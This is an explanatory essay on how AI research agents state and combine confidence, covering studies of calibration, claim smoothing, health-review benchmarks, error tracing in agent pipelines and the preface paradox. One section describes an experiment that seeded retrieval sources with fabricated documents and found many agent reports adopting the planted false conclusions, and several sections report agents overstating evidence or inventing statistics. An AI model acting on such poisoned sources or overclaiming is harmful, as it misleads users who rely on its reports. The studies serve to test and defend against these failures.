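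The same pattern appears in a newer model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, for 960 probabilities. It gave only eight different values, and 70% of its answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. When a research system puts 0.95 next to each of 20 findings, the figure may be little more than the model's usual way of writing "fairly sure". If so, the 36% that comes from multiplying the 20 figures has no basis either.

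Henry and colleagues also tried using agreement to measure confidence. They ran Sonnet 4.5 three times, with three candidate diagnoses per run, and added a second opinion from Llama 3.3 70B. Their score combined the stability of the verdicts, the agreement between the models and the validity of the cited evidence. It varied far more than the stated confidence, but its AUROC against the majority verdict was only 0.55. The candidates were often the same wrong answer. In three cases with confirmed faults, all nine candidates reported no issue.

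One of their examples shows how confidence in a finding can mislead readers about the conclusion drawn from it. A device tried to look up a web address through a secure service, got no reply, and then looked it up successfully through the ordinary one. Sonnet 4.5 cited real messages and correctly noticed the failed attempt, but concluded that the whole lookup had failed. A perfectly calibrated confidence score for the finding that the secure request got no reply would have been high, but it would not have shown that the conclusion was wrong.

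### Good figures for the steps, a bad one for the whole

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use the example of a coin to show that even perfectly calibrated figures for a system's findings would not be enough to give a calibrated conclusion.

An agent takes two steps and succeeds only if both succeed. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent gives each a confidence of ½, so its confidences are calibrated. Multiplying them gives a ¼ chance of overall success. But if one coin flip decides both steps and both succeed on heads, the true chance is ½. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the true chance is 0. The agent's confidences are the same in both cases, so nobody could work out the chance of overall success from them alone.

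As before, multiplication gives the exact answer if each factor is the probability that a finding is true given that all the earlier ones are. In the coin example, the first factor is ½ in both cases, and the second factor is 1 in the first case and 0 in the other. In the supplier example, the system would have to estimate how likely the twelfth finding is to be true if the first eleven are. Asking the model how sure it is of the twelfth finding alone gives a different number.

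Lin and colleagues also work out how different. Let $p$ be the ordinary probability that a step succeeds, $S$ the chance that all the steps before it succeeded, and $r$ the correlation between the two. The factor to multiply by is then

$$q = p + r\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(1-S)}{S}}$$

For a finding that is 95% reliable and a correlation of 0.1, the correct factor depends on $S$, the chance that everything before the finding is right. It is about 95.7% when $S$ is 90% and about 97.2% when $S$ is 50%. The same weak correlation matters more as the chain gets longer, because $S$ falls with every step and the correction grows as $S$ falls.

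The coin argument depends on what counts as a successful step. An evaluator could count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. If the steps never succeed together, the first step would then count as a failure even on heads, and a confidence of ½ would no longer be calibrated. This definition removes the problem, but nobody can observe whether a step meets it while the agent is working, and estimating that is as hard as estimating whether the whole task will succeed.

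The argument also assumes that one failed step makes the whole result wrong. That is true of a conjunctive conclusion such as "the supplier meets all 20 requirements", but not of a conclusion that can still hold when some findings are wrong, or of an agent that can notice and correct a mistake.

### What went wrong in practice

In real systems, miscalibrated confidence in individual steps may cause more error than ignoring how the steps are related. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions, drawn from maths and trivia sets, and multiplied its stated confidences. The calibration error was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the discrepancy and dependence contributed 0.048. But the questions were unrelated by design, so one error had little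 chance of causing another.

An error of five points per finding would compound in the same way in the hospital's report. If the system states 95% confidence in each of 20 independent findings but is right 90% of the time, it will calculate a 36% chance that all 20 are true, when the real chance is 12%.

Errors affected each other more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. Lin and colleagues gave agents up to 50 steps and counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying together the accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all were right, but the observed figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Errors tended to fall in the same runs, which left more runs without any.

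At every step, the agents also had to state the probability that the whole task would succeed. This table shows how many percentage points the stated probability was above or below the actual success rate. HotpotQA is a set of questions that an agent answers by looking up articles.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
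| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four became much more overconfident as a run went on. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually finished in two or three steps, so its late figure is based on only 13 steps. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its forecasts had about twice the calibration error.

Part of the explanation is that successful runs end early. An ALFWorld agent that is still searching for a saucepan at step 45 will probably fail, and the forecasts didn't fall enough to reflect this. For Qwen3.5-9B, a simple rule based on the number of steps taken had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the model's own forecast. Llama 3.1 8B's forecast scored 0.293, so it tended to be higher in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs were short, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts did beat the step count.

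The first mistakes also came early and with high confidence. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama 3.1 8B. The models' average confidence in their action at that step was 0.86 and 0.84, respectively. Only 10% and 8% of these runs went on to succeed.

These tests are only loosely comparable to research reports, because a late step usually belongs to a run that has gone badly, which isn't true of a report's last paragraph. But they show a risk in calibrating all forecasts together. When Lin and colleagues fitted a single correction to all of Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts, the overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, while overconfidence at late steps hardly changed. A developer who pools a report's findings with its conclusion could likewise reduce the overall error and leave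 the conclusion overconfident, since the findings far outnumber the conclusion.

The more direct remedy is to calibrate the conclusions themselves by checking how many past conclusions were right. In the four-question chains, a learned rule for combining the same confidences removed most of the error. But the rule had to be learned from known answers, which open-ended reports rarely have.

### A report-writing agent that scores its claims

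Yuan and colleagues built their system with this lack of answers in mind. It breaks a report into smaller questions, and a confidence head scores the evidence after each search or page. The head learned to do this during reinforcement learning, which used rewards to encourage both accurate answers and appropriate confidence. The score measures support from the evidence, not the probability of being right.

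In one published example, the system was asked about the principles of the Chinese investor Duan Yongping. It searched the web and gave a score of 3. It then opened a page listing three principles (no short selling, no borrowing, and no investments one doesn't understand), and the score rose to 8. The final answer got a 7. But the page text was one sentence that the search results had already shown in full, so at least in this case, something other than new evidence raised the score from 3 to 8.

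The finished report compares Duan with Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, and most of its claims have a confidence score. Yuan and colleagues treat scores above 6 as high confidence and scores below 4 as low. They describe high-confidence claims as typically well documented. Their two examples are the 63.33% of Duan's portfolio held in Apple and Buffett's preference for companies with lasting competitive advantages, such as Coca-Cola. But in the report, the Apple figure has a 6, the general claim about Buffett a 5 and the Coca-Cola holding a 3, so none of them counts as high confidence under their cut-off.

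The introduction and the closing passage, which the Writer module adds at the end, contain the report's broadest statements but no scores. The closing passage recommends that today's investors take a long-term perspective. A reader can therefore see how well the evidence supports the figure for Duan's stake in Apple, but not how well it supports the advice drawn from all three careers.

Yuan and colleagues also state that their method "significantly increases user trust". Their evidence is two question-answering benchmarks, an automatic rating of report quality and the case study, none of which measured how much users trusted a report. On the benchmark that measured calibration, the system had a normalized error of 0.34, so its scores were still far from reliable. Even a real rise in trust would be hard to interpret, because good scores should make readers trust some claims more and others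 less.

### Whether models combine probabilities correctly

A system with no separate score for its conclusion relies on the model to judge how the findings combine. The simplest test of that judgement is whether the model treats "probably A" and "probably B" as implying "probably A and B", which they don't. If "probably" means more than 50%, and A and B are independent and each 60% likely, the chance that both are true is only 36%. The inference is safe for two findings at 95%, because the chance that both are true is at least 90%. But once there are fourteen independent findings at 95%, the chance that all of them are true falls below 50%.

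*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests 29 models on this inference in two wordings. In the first, two people will each probably be at a party, and the model has to judge whether both will probably be there. In the second, one person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. On average, the models correctly rejected the inference 52% of the time in the first wording and 39% in the second.

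The averages include very small models, and results for individual models range from 0% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the inference almost every time in both wordings (99% and 100%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time for two people at a party but only 56% of the time for one person doing two things. Qwen3 14B's rates for the same two wordings were 100% and 4%. Only five of the 29 models rejected the inference at least 90% of the time in both wordings.

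The second wording is closer to a research report, where most findings concern the same company, but it is a flawed test. Someone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it, so the probability of both attending and presenting is about the same as the probability of presenting. A model that accepts the inference may be sensibly taking this into account. The 39% therefore probably overstates how often models make the mistake, and the results for the first wording are better evidence.

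High scores can be misleading too, because the correct answer is "no" and some models tend to answer "no" whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from "probably A and B" to "probably A", which is valid. GPT-5.4-mini rejected the invalid inference about 95% of the time but accepted the valid one only 23% or 66% of the time, depending on which person the question named. Opus 4.7 accepted the valid one 82% or 95% of the time, so its near-perfect rejection of the invalid one is more convincing, though a tendency to answer "no" may still have contributed a little. Gemma 4 31B got both inferences right every time.

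Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever the model allowed it, and for the open-weight models they counted only the first word of the answer, so their figures describe quick judgements. A research system that reasons before writing its conclusion may do considerably better, though we can't tell from the benchmark by how much.

Results for numerical judgements are more favourable. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for probability ratings and, by Hasan and colleagues' account, found them internally consistent, more so than people's. Hasan and colleagues regard their own results as contradicting this, but they did not test GPT-5. They also asked for yes-or-no answers in varying forms, while the GPT-5 study asked for numbers in one fixed form. Both results could be right, because a model may give sensible numbers when asked for them and still write "probably"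 too freely.

Li and colleagues tested two other basic rules of probability, though none about "A and B". The chances of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and so must the chances of three labels when exactly one applies. The researchers asked about each label separately for 160 items, such as pairs of sentences where the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They ran Qwen with step-by-step reasoning turned off and measured its confidence in two ways, from the probability of the first word of its answer and from the number it wrote when asked for its confidence. The second and third columns of figures show how many times, out of 480 pairs, a system gave a statement and its negation probabilities that were both above 50% or both below 50%.

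| System | Average error for a statement and its negation | Both above 50% | Both below 50% | Average sum for three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 4 | 196 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 47 | 10 | 1.03 |

Li and colleagues measured the same model's confidence in two ways and found opposite errors. The model often rejected both "the label is X" and "the label is not X" when they used its first-word probabilities, but more often accepted both when they used the confidence numbers it stated. A developer who sets an assertion threshold using one method can't safely apply it to confidence figures from the other.

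Jev was the most consistent of the three on negation, but it gave each single label about 0.047 too much probability on average. Over three labels the excess came to 0.14, so its answers were inconsistent as a set even though each was reasonable on its own. Its errors were also largest where it was least certain.

Checks like these could be useful for research systems because they need no answer key. A developer could ask for the probability that the supplier is solvent, then for the probability that it is not, and see whether the two add up to 100%, without knowing anything about the supplier. Such a check is easy to pass, though, since a model that answers 50% to both questions for every company would pass it.

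## How written conclusions come to claim more than the evidence

A system that judges its evidence well can still overstate it when it writes the conclusion. Suppose two hospitals report few faults with a supplier's pumps after a year on their wards, and an ambulance service reports repeated battery failures. The system describes all three experiences correctly but then writes that the pumps have proved reliable, which the evidence supports only for hospital wards.

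*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines *smoothing* as stating a conclusion more decisively or broadly than the cited evidence, taken together, warrants. The term applies only if some of the evidence supports at least part of the claim; otherwise, the system has made the claim up.

These examples come mostly from reports on AI research. One report concluded that combining three techniques that reduce the computation AI models need would let models grow very large without slowing down. Its sources showed that each technique saves computation in some settings, but none included a test of all three together. Another report attributed advantages that some image-recognition models have in particular comparisons to the whole family of models. Elsewhere, a report said that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that the method only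 reduces. A fact-checker that tests one citation at a time could easily pass such sentences, because each source supports part of the claim.

Summaries of single papers also overstate the evidence. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten language models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. Singha Roy and colleagues report that most models generalised more broadly than the original texts, and that their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise. An AI system writing a research report has more chances to overgeneralise, since it may summarise each source and then summarise those summaries.

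### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing with a series of language-model steps called SmoothScore:

1. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies each one in full.
2. Two agents read every document that the report cites. One collects evidence for the conclusion, and the other collects evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. A model works out which separate questions the evidence bears on. These are the conclusion's "aspects", such as performance or cost.
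4. The model files each piece of evidence under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it supports.
5. A judge model compares the conclusion with the sorted evidence and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

In the first step, the model has to copy every hedge and condition. If it dropped "on hospital wards" from a sentence, the judge would fault the report for a claim that isn't in it.

Sorting evidence by aspect allows a fair comparison. One report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens, the way language models generate text, looks more promising than the older diffusion method. A paper it cited supports this, because people rated images from a model called Emu3 above those from a diffusion model. But a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower than that diffusion model on a benchmark. Both results concern performance, so the judge sees them side by side. Counting the documents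 for and against the claim would hide the conflict, since both results are in one document.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, the comparison or the degree of confidence |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion, or make it mixed |
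| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe. What evidence can contradict a conclusion depends on its wording. A report of one pump that didn't run for ten hours would disprove "these pumps always run for ten hours" but not "these pumps can run for ten hours."

### How often systems smooth their conclusions

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. Four were general models with web search: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others were Gemini Deep Research and two open-source research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. This table gives the results for the largest set, 65 questions about AI research.

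| System | Material smoothing | Severe smoothing | Mean score | Documents per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% | 1.93 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% | 1.95 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 2.36 | 18.8 |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% | 2.50 | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 2.52 | 21.6 |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% | 2.57 | 17.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% | 3.27 | 39.2 |

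The other three sets gave similar results. Every system materially smoothed at least 22% of its conclusions on every set. The systems differed more in severe smoothing, which affected 22–35% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions, depending on the set, and 1–4% of those from the two GPT-5.6 models. Even Luna, one of the best systems, materially smoothed about two of the roughly seven main conclusions in each report.

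Some questions seem to encourage AI systems to leave out uncertainty. When a user asks which of two methods is more promising and why, the question assumes that one is, and the systems tended to drop qualifications to justify a choice. "Which supplier should we choose?" is the same kind of question. Broad requests for an overview were also risky, because a system could turn one finding into a statement about the whole field.

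### How far to trust the model judge

The percentages depend on GPT-5's judgement, because it gives the scores. Two annotators scored 73 of the conclusions with the same rubric, without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5 matched the first annotator's score exactly for 56% of the conclusions and came within one point for 93%. The two annotators were about as close to each other, at 58% and 96%. But the first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored that high. Many of the conclusions counted as materially smoothed are therefore borderline, and a careful reader might have asked only for a caveat.

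The conclusions in this check came from three systems. Two other models also scored them, with these average results:

| Scorer | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four rank the systems in the same order, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 simply favours another OpenAI model. They disagree about how bad the smoothing is, so the ranking is better established than any of the percentages. By Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, the average Gemini conclusion needs recasting, while by the human scores it falls between needing a caveat and needing a revision. The gap between Luna and Gemini is 1.33 points in GPT-5's scores but only 0.75 in the annotator's.

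### More citations, less reading

Systems that cite more documents tend to smooth more. Across the 28 combinations of system and question set, the rank correlation between the number of documents and the smoothing score is 0.37. Within a single system, the average correlation is only 0.03, so a Gemini report with 50 sources is hardly more likely to overclaim than one with 30.

This pattern probably appears because the number of citations mostly indicates which system wrote the report. Gemini Deep Research cites the most documents, but it also writes the longest reports and uses the most conclusive language, and any of its other design choices could cause the smoothing. The 28 combinations come from only seven systems, so one extreme system has a lot of influence. QUEST doesn't fit the pattern, since it uses about as many documents as Sol but smooths about twice as many conclusions. Telling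 a system to cite fewer sources probably wouldn't make it more careful.

AI systems might overstate findings less often if they read the sources they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, the systems relied on search results, which in Luna's case contained a median of 585 characters per page. A study's limitations are rarely in the first few lines, so a system may overstate a source without having read those limitations.

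To test this, the researchers had both models write the reports again with the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions with material smoothing.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Instructions only | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents only | 23.4% | 50.7% |
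| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Each change helped somewhat on its own, and together they removed more than half of the material smoothing. Instructing a model to mention limitations does little if it hasn't seen them. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the model was instructed to do much the same thing that the judge rewards. The new reports were also 30–40% longer than the originals.

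The changed conclusions were still informative. One original report, on how AI systems can keep old knowledge while learning new things, recommended "soft" protection for important parts of a model and rejected freezing them permanently, even though its sources included evidence that freezing works. The rewritten version still recommended protecting those parts but listed freezing as one of several ways to do it, and the score improved from 4 to 1.

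### Health conclusions checked against expert reviews

SmoothScore compares a conclusion with the documents that the system chose to cite. A conclusion can be faithful to those documents and still be wrong if the system missed the most important study. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares conclusions with systematic reviews from Cochrane, the medical evidence organisation. Its benchmark, SciConBench, turns each review's objectives into a question and uses the review's conclusions as the reference answer. Monthly updates had brought it to 9,214 questions by October 2026.

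An agent can often find the Cochrane review online and copy the answer. Jung and colleagues therefore block the review, pages that mention it, and search results published after it. They call this setting the clean room. They ran the main tests on 268 reviews too recent to be in the tested models' training data.

A model splits each agent's answer into single facts, and another model labels each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or not supported. If the review supports a share $S$ of the facts and contradicts a share $C$, then

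$$\text{precision} = S\,(1 - C)$$

Recall is the share of the reference answer's facts that the agent's answer contains. The factual F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an answer contains 30 facts. The review supports 15 of them and contradicts three, and the answer covers four of the ten reference facts. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, its recall is 0.4, and its F1 is about 0.42.

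That would have beaten the average score of every first-round system when the reviews were blocked. The best of these, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.337 with the block and 0.508 without it. The reviews' own conclusions score 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submit them as answers. This shows that the scoring method can give a good answer a high score, but not what an independent expert would score.

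Newer models do better, though not in every respect. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues published results for seven of them on 185 more recent reviews, again with the source reviews blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 of 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Its recall was 0.450, compared with 0.342 for o3-deep-research in the first round, but its precision was almost the same (0.440 against 0.441). The two rounds used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gain seems to come from covering more of the reference answer rather than from writing fewer unsupported statements.

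In the first round, 94–100% of conclusions contained at least one fact that the review did not support, whether or not the agents could find the review. The rate per fact is more informative, because one unsupported fact is enough to count a conclusion, and an answer from o3-deep-research contained about 30 facts on average. With the reviews blocked, the reviews supported 45.0% of o3-deep-research's facts and contradicted 6.3%, and the remaining 48.7% were "not supported".

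The label "not supported" covers anything the review doesn't mention, including true facts about trials or outcomes it omits. The judge can also be too literal. One answer stated that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute respiratory or sinus infections. Two doctors found support for this in a review that reported no benefit for persistent symptoms of the common cold, but the judge rejected the statement because the terms were different. The doctors agreed with each other on only 69% of such labels.

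Contradictions are better evidence of error. Depending on the system and setting, 45–84% of conclusions contained at least one. Even with the reviews available, OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, contradicted the review in 51% of its answers, and Google's AI Overviews did so in 56%.

An AI's answer can contradict a systematic review without overclaiming. Asked about surgery for a type of brain haemorrhage, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no significant improvement in survival, whereas the Cochrane review concluded that surgery may reduce deaths. The agent could have described those trials correctly and still missed what the wider evidence showed. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro called a diet "a powerful intervention" for preventing heart disease and cited high-quality evidence, but the review found the effect on major outcomes inconclusive, with low or very low certainty.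 Leaving out that uncertainty could change what a patient does.

Jung and colleagues also read 20 agent logs to see what had gone wrong. In 18, the agent made mistakes while combining the evidence, such as turning "very uncertain" into a claim that a treatment works, or giving precise effect sizes that no retrieved source contained. In six, it had problems finding or choosing sources. Twenty logs are too few to give exact rates, but better searching alone would not have fixed most of these answers.

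### Where errors enter the pipeline

In a system of several agents, the final writer may repeat another agent's mistake or make a new one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by checking each agent's sentences only against the material that agent received. If a searcher invents a statistic and the writer repeats it accurately, the method attributes the error to the searcher.

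They tested three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. The table shows the share of sampled outputs with a mistake.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying snippets from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
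| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets it took from single documents and in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to summarise several. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of combining sources, because a snippet is a verbatim copy and can fail only by losing necessary context, while a written sentence can also have missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's summaries of single documents are a fairer comparison because they are also newly written. Only 0.9% of their sentences had a mistake, even though MS-Agent uses its weakest model, GPT-5 nano, to write them. Summarising one document seems easy even for a small model, and mistakes become common when an agent has to combine several.

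In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the agents that assemble the final report made fewer mistakes than the agents just before them, and a smaller share of their mistakes was content that their input didn't support. In AI-Q, such content made up 79% of the mistakes in the research notes but 31% of the final writer's mistakes. That works out to about 56% of all sentences in the notes and about 10% of the final writer's sentences.

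Information doesn't necessarily become more accurate as it passes through more agents. Both systems use their strongest models for the last step, which Hirsch and colleagues consider a plausible explanation for the lower error rate there. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model for every step, and its final writer was its least accurate agent, with mistakes in 92.5% of sentences. Manual checks showed that it often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Nobody has yet run one system with the models swapped between roles, so the explanation is untested.

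The final writer can cause most of the errors that readers see, even if it makes errors less often than the research notes do. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports to the final writer, although its error rate was less than half that of the notes. The final writer chooses what to keep from the notes and writes the last version, so it can remove earlier mistakes and add its own. About 30% of the errors it added were unsupported content. The rest were citation faults, which may leave a true claim without a usable source.

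The researchers then gave AI-Q's final writer the original snippets instead of the notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The overall quality score barely changed. For the hospital's report, this would mean writing the conclusion directly from the certificate and the accounts instead of from a summary of them.

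### Interpretations in an AI scientist's reports

Edison Scientific's Kosmos system analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes scientific reports. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports without seeing the code or papers it cited. They tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it themselves. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

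| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The interpretations, which combine the data with the literature, were much less accurate than the other two types of statement. They made up less than a fifth of the sample, so their lower accuracy is not apparent from the overall figure of 79.4%. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

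The gap doesn't by itself prove that Kosmos interprets badly. Suppose an interpretation depends on two data findings and one literature finding, whose errors are independent. Even with perfect reasoning, all three findings would be true only 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 = 60% of the time, close to the observed rate. An interpretation can also be right by luck even if a finding behind it is wrong. To separate inherited errors from new ones, the scientists would have needed to check each interpretation against the findings it used, as Hirsch and colleagues did for each agent.

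In at least one case, Kosmos's interpretation went further than its data allowed. It analysed brain chemistry in mice whose bodies had cooled, a state that protects the brain from injury. Its measurements were nearly identical to those of the human researchers, and it correctly identified the main change, in the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then argued that the brain was recycling these molecules and ruled out the production of new ones. The data contained only the amounts present at one moment, not the rates at which cells produced them. Mitchener and colleagues point out that such data can't settle the question. Checking the numbers would not have exposed the problem, because they were correct.

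### When the sources are wrong

A system can also represent its sources accurately and still reach a false conclusion because a source is false. Such a conclusion would get a good SmoothScore, since the evidence it cites supports it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens. They invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, generated documents that supported it, and placed them among the sources that research agents could retrieve. They counted a failure only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

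In one experiment, two open-source research systems each ran with three different language models. Without false documents, no report endorsed the false conclusions. With one false document, an average of 54.7% did. The figure was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so the systems apparently did not need a second source to accept a claim. Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusions less often with one document, at 27%, but reached 54% with three. The extra documents made the claim look better supported, although they all came from the same generator and together were no better evidence than one.

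In the open-source systems, reports also adopted the false conclusion more often when the documents looked like scientific papers (61.0%) than when they looked like social media posts (37.5%). Citing a more prestigious institution had a similar but smaller effect.

Timing made the largest difference. The share of reports that adopted the false documents' conclusion was 40.5% when the documents were available from the start, 44.2% when they arrived during the research, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final writing. This may be because an earlier arrival leaves time for other evidence to displace the false claim, while a late one goes straight into the conclusion. If the supplier's press release is the last thing the system reads, it may outweigh weeks-old notes on battery failures because nothing comes after it.

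Zhu and colleagues used a document only if five models with web search all recognised it as misleading when checking it was their only task. One of the five, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, still adopted the false conclusions in 60–65% of cases when it was running the research. This shows that a model may not use its ability to check claims unless something prompts it to. The result doesn't measure how often models catch false sources in general, because the researchers revised or discarded any document that a model failed to flag.

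Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one of the open-source systems, which helped only partly. They told the system to treat retrieved information as unverified until other sources confirmed it, and they added a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim. Without these defences, 60–76% of the system's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. With both, the figure fell to 15% for the best model but only to 62% for the worst. The checking agent searched the same collection of sources, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

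## The preface paradox: asserting each finding but not all of them together

Better reading and checking would remove many of these errors, but not all. Even a careful system will have good reason to believe each of its findings and also to doubt that they are all true. Philosophers have argued since about 1960 over whether it can be rational to do both.

The best-known version of the problem comes from the logician David Makinson. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes authors who thank their colleagues and take the blame for any remaining errors. Some say outright that there are errors, as R. L. Wilder did in the preface to a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics. Such an author believes every statement in the book, but because readers have sent him corrections to his earlier books, he also believes that at least one statement in the new one is false.

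These beliefs can't all be true, but it is hard to say which the author should give up. He has no reason to drop any particular statement, and dropping the admission of error would look arrogant. Makinson points out that a philosopher would seem rash to say "All my present philosophical views are correct" and sensible to expect some of them to be wrong.

### The two paradoxes step by step

A few years earlier, the philosopher Henry Kyburg had described a similar problem about a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose, so it seems reasonable to accept (treat as simply true) that it will lose, even though one of the tickets will win.

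Three principles, each plausible by itself, produce both paradoxes:

1. *Sufficiency*: one may accept any claim whose probability reaches a certain threshold below 1.
2. *Closure under conjunction*: whoever may accept A and may accept B may accept "A and B".
3. *Consistency*: one may never accept a contradiction.

The table applies them, with a threshold of 0.95, to the lottery and to a research report with 59 independent findings, each 95% likely to be true.

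| What one may accept | Lottery | Report | Principle used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim separately | "Ticket 1 will lose", and so on (99.9% each) | Each finding (95% each) | Sufficiency |
| All the claims together | "Every ticket will lose" (0%) | "All 59 findings are true" (4.8%) | Closure, repeatedly |
| The opposite | "One ticket will win" (100%) | "At least one finding is false" (95.2%) | Sufficiency |
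| Both at once | "Every ticket will lose and one will win" | "All 59 are true and at least one is false" | Closure |

Consistency forbids the last row, so at least one of the three principles has to go.

The report in the table has 59 findings because that is the smallest number that produces the contradiction. In the hospital's report, with 20 findings, the chance of at least one error is only 64%, so neither "all 20 are true" nor "at least one is false" is probable enough for the system to accept. But closure still permits the system to accept that all 20 are true, which is probably false.

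Makinson's own argument requires fewer assumptions. It doesn't involve probabilities, because the author's reasons for each statement are whatever he gives in the book. It doesn't require Closure either, because the author's beliefs already conflict as a set. Closure only turns the conflict into a single self-contradictory belief.

The lottery differs from a report in two ways that matter for the replies. One of the lottery claims is certainly false, but all of a report's findings could be true. Also, if 999 tickets have lost, the last one must have won, whereas if 58 findings have proved true, the last is still 95% likely to be true, or more likely if errors tend to occur together.

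The evidence also differs, because the finding that the supplier's quality certificate is current rests on the certificate itself, while the only reason to think that ticket 1 will lose is the number of tickets, which applies equally to the winning ticket. If the finding about the certificate is false, something has gone wrong, such as a misread date, but a ticket can win without anything going wrong. A research system can still be close to the lottery case if its only ground for a finding is that 95% of its findings are usually true, since it has the same ground for the false ones.

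### Giving up closure

Kyburg kept Sufficiency and Consistency but rejected Closure, and he mockingly called the urge to join accepted claims together "conjunctivitis". On his view, one may accept that each ticket will lose without accepting that all of them will, so the contradiction never arises.

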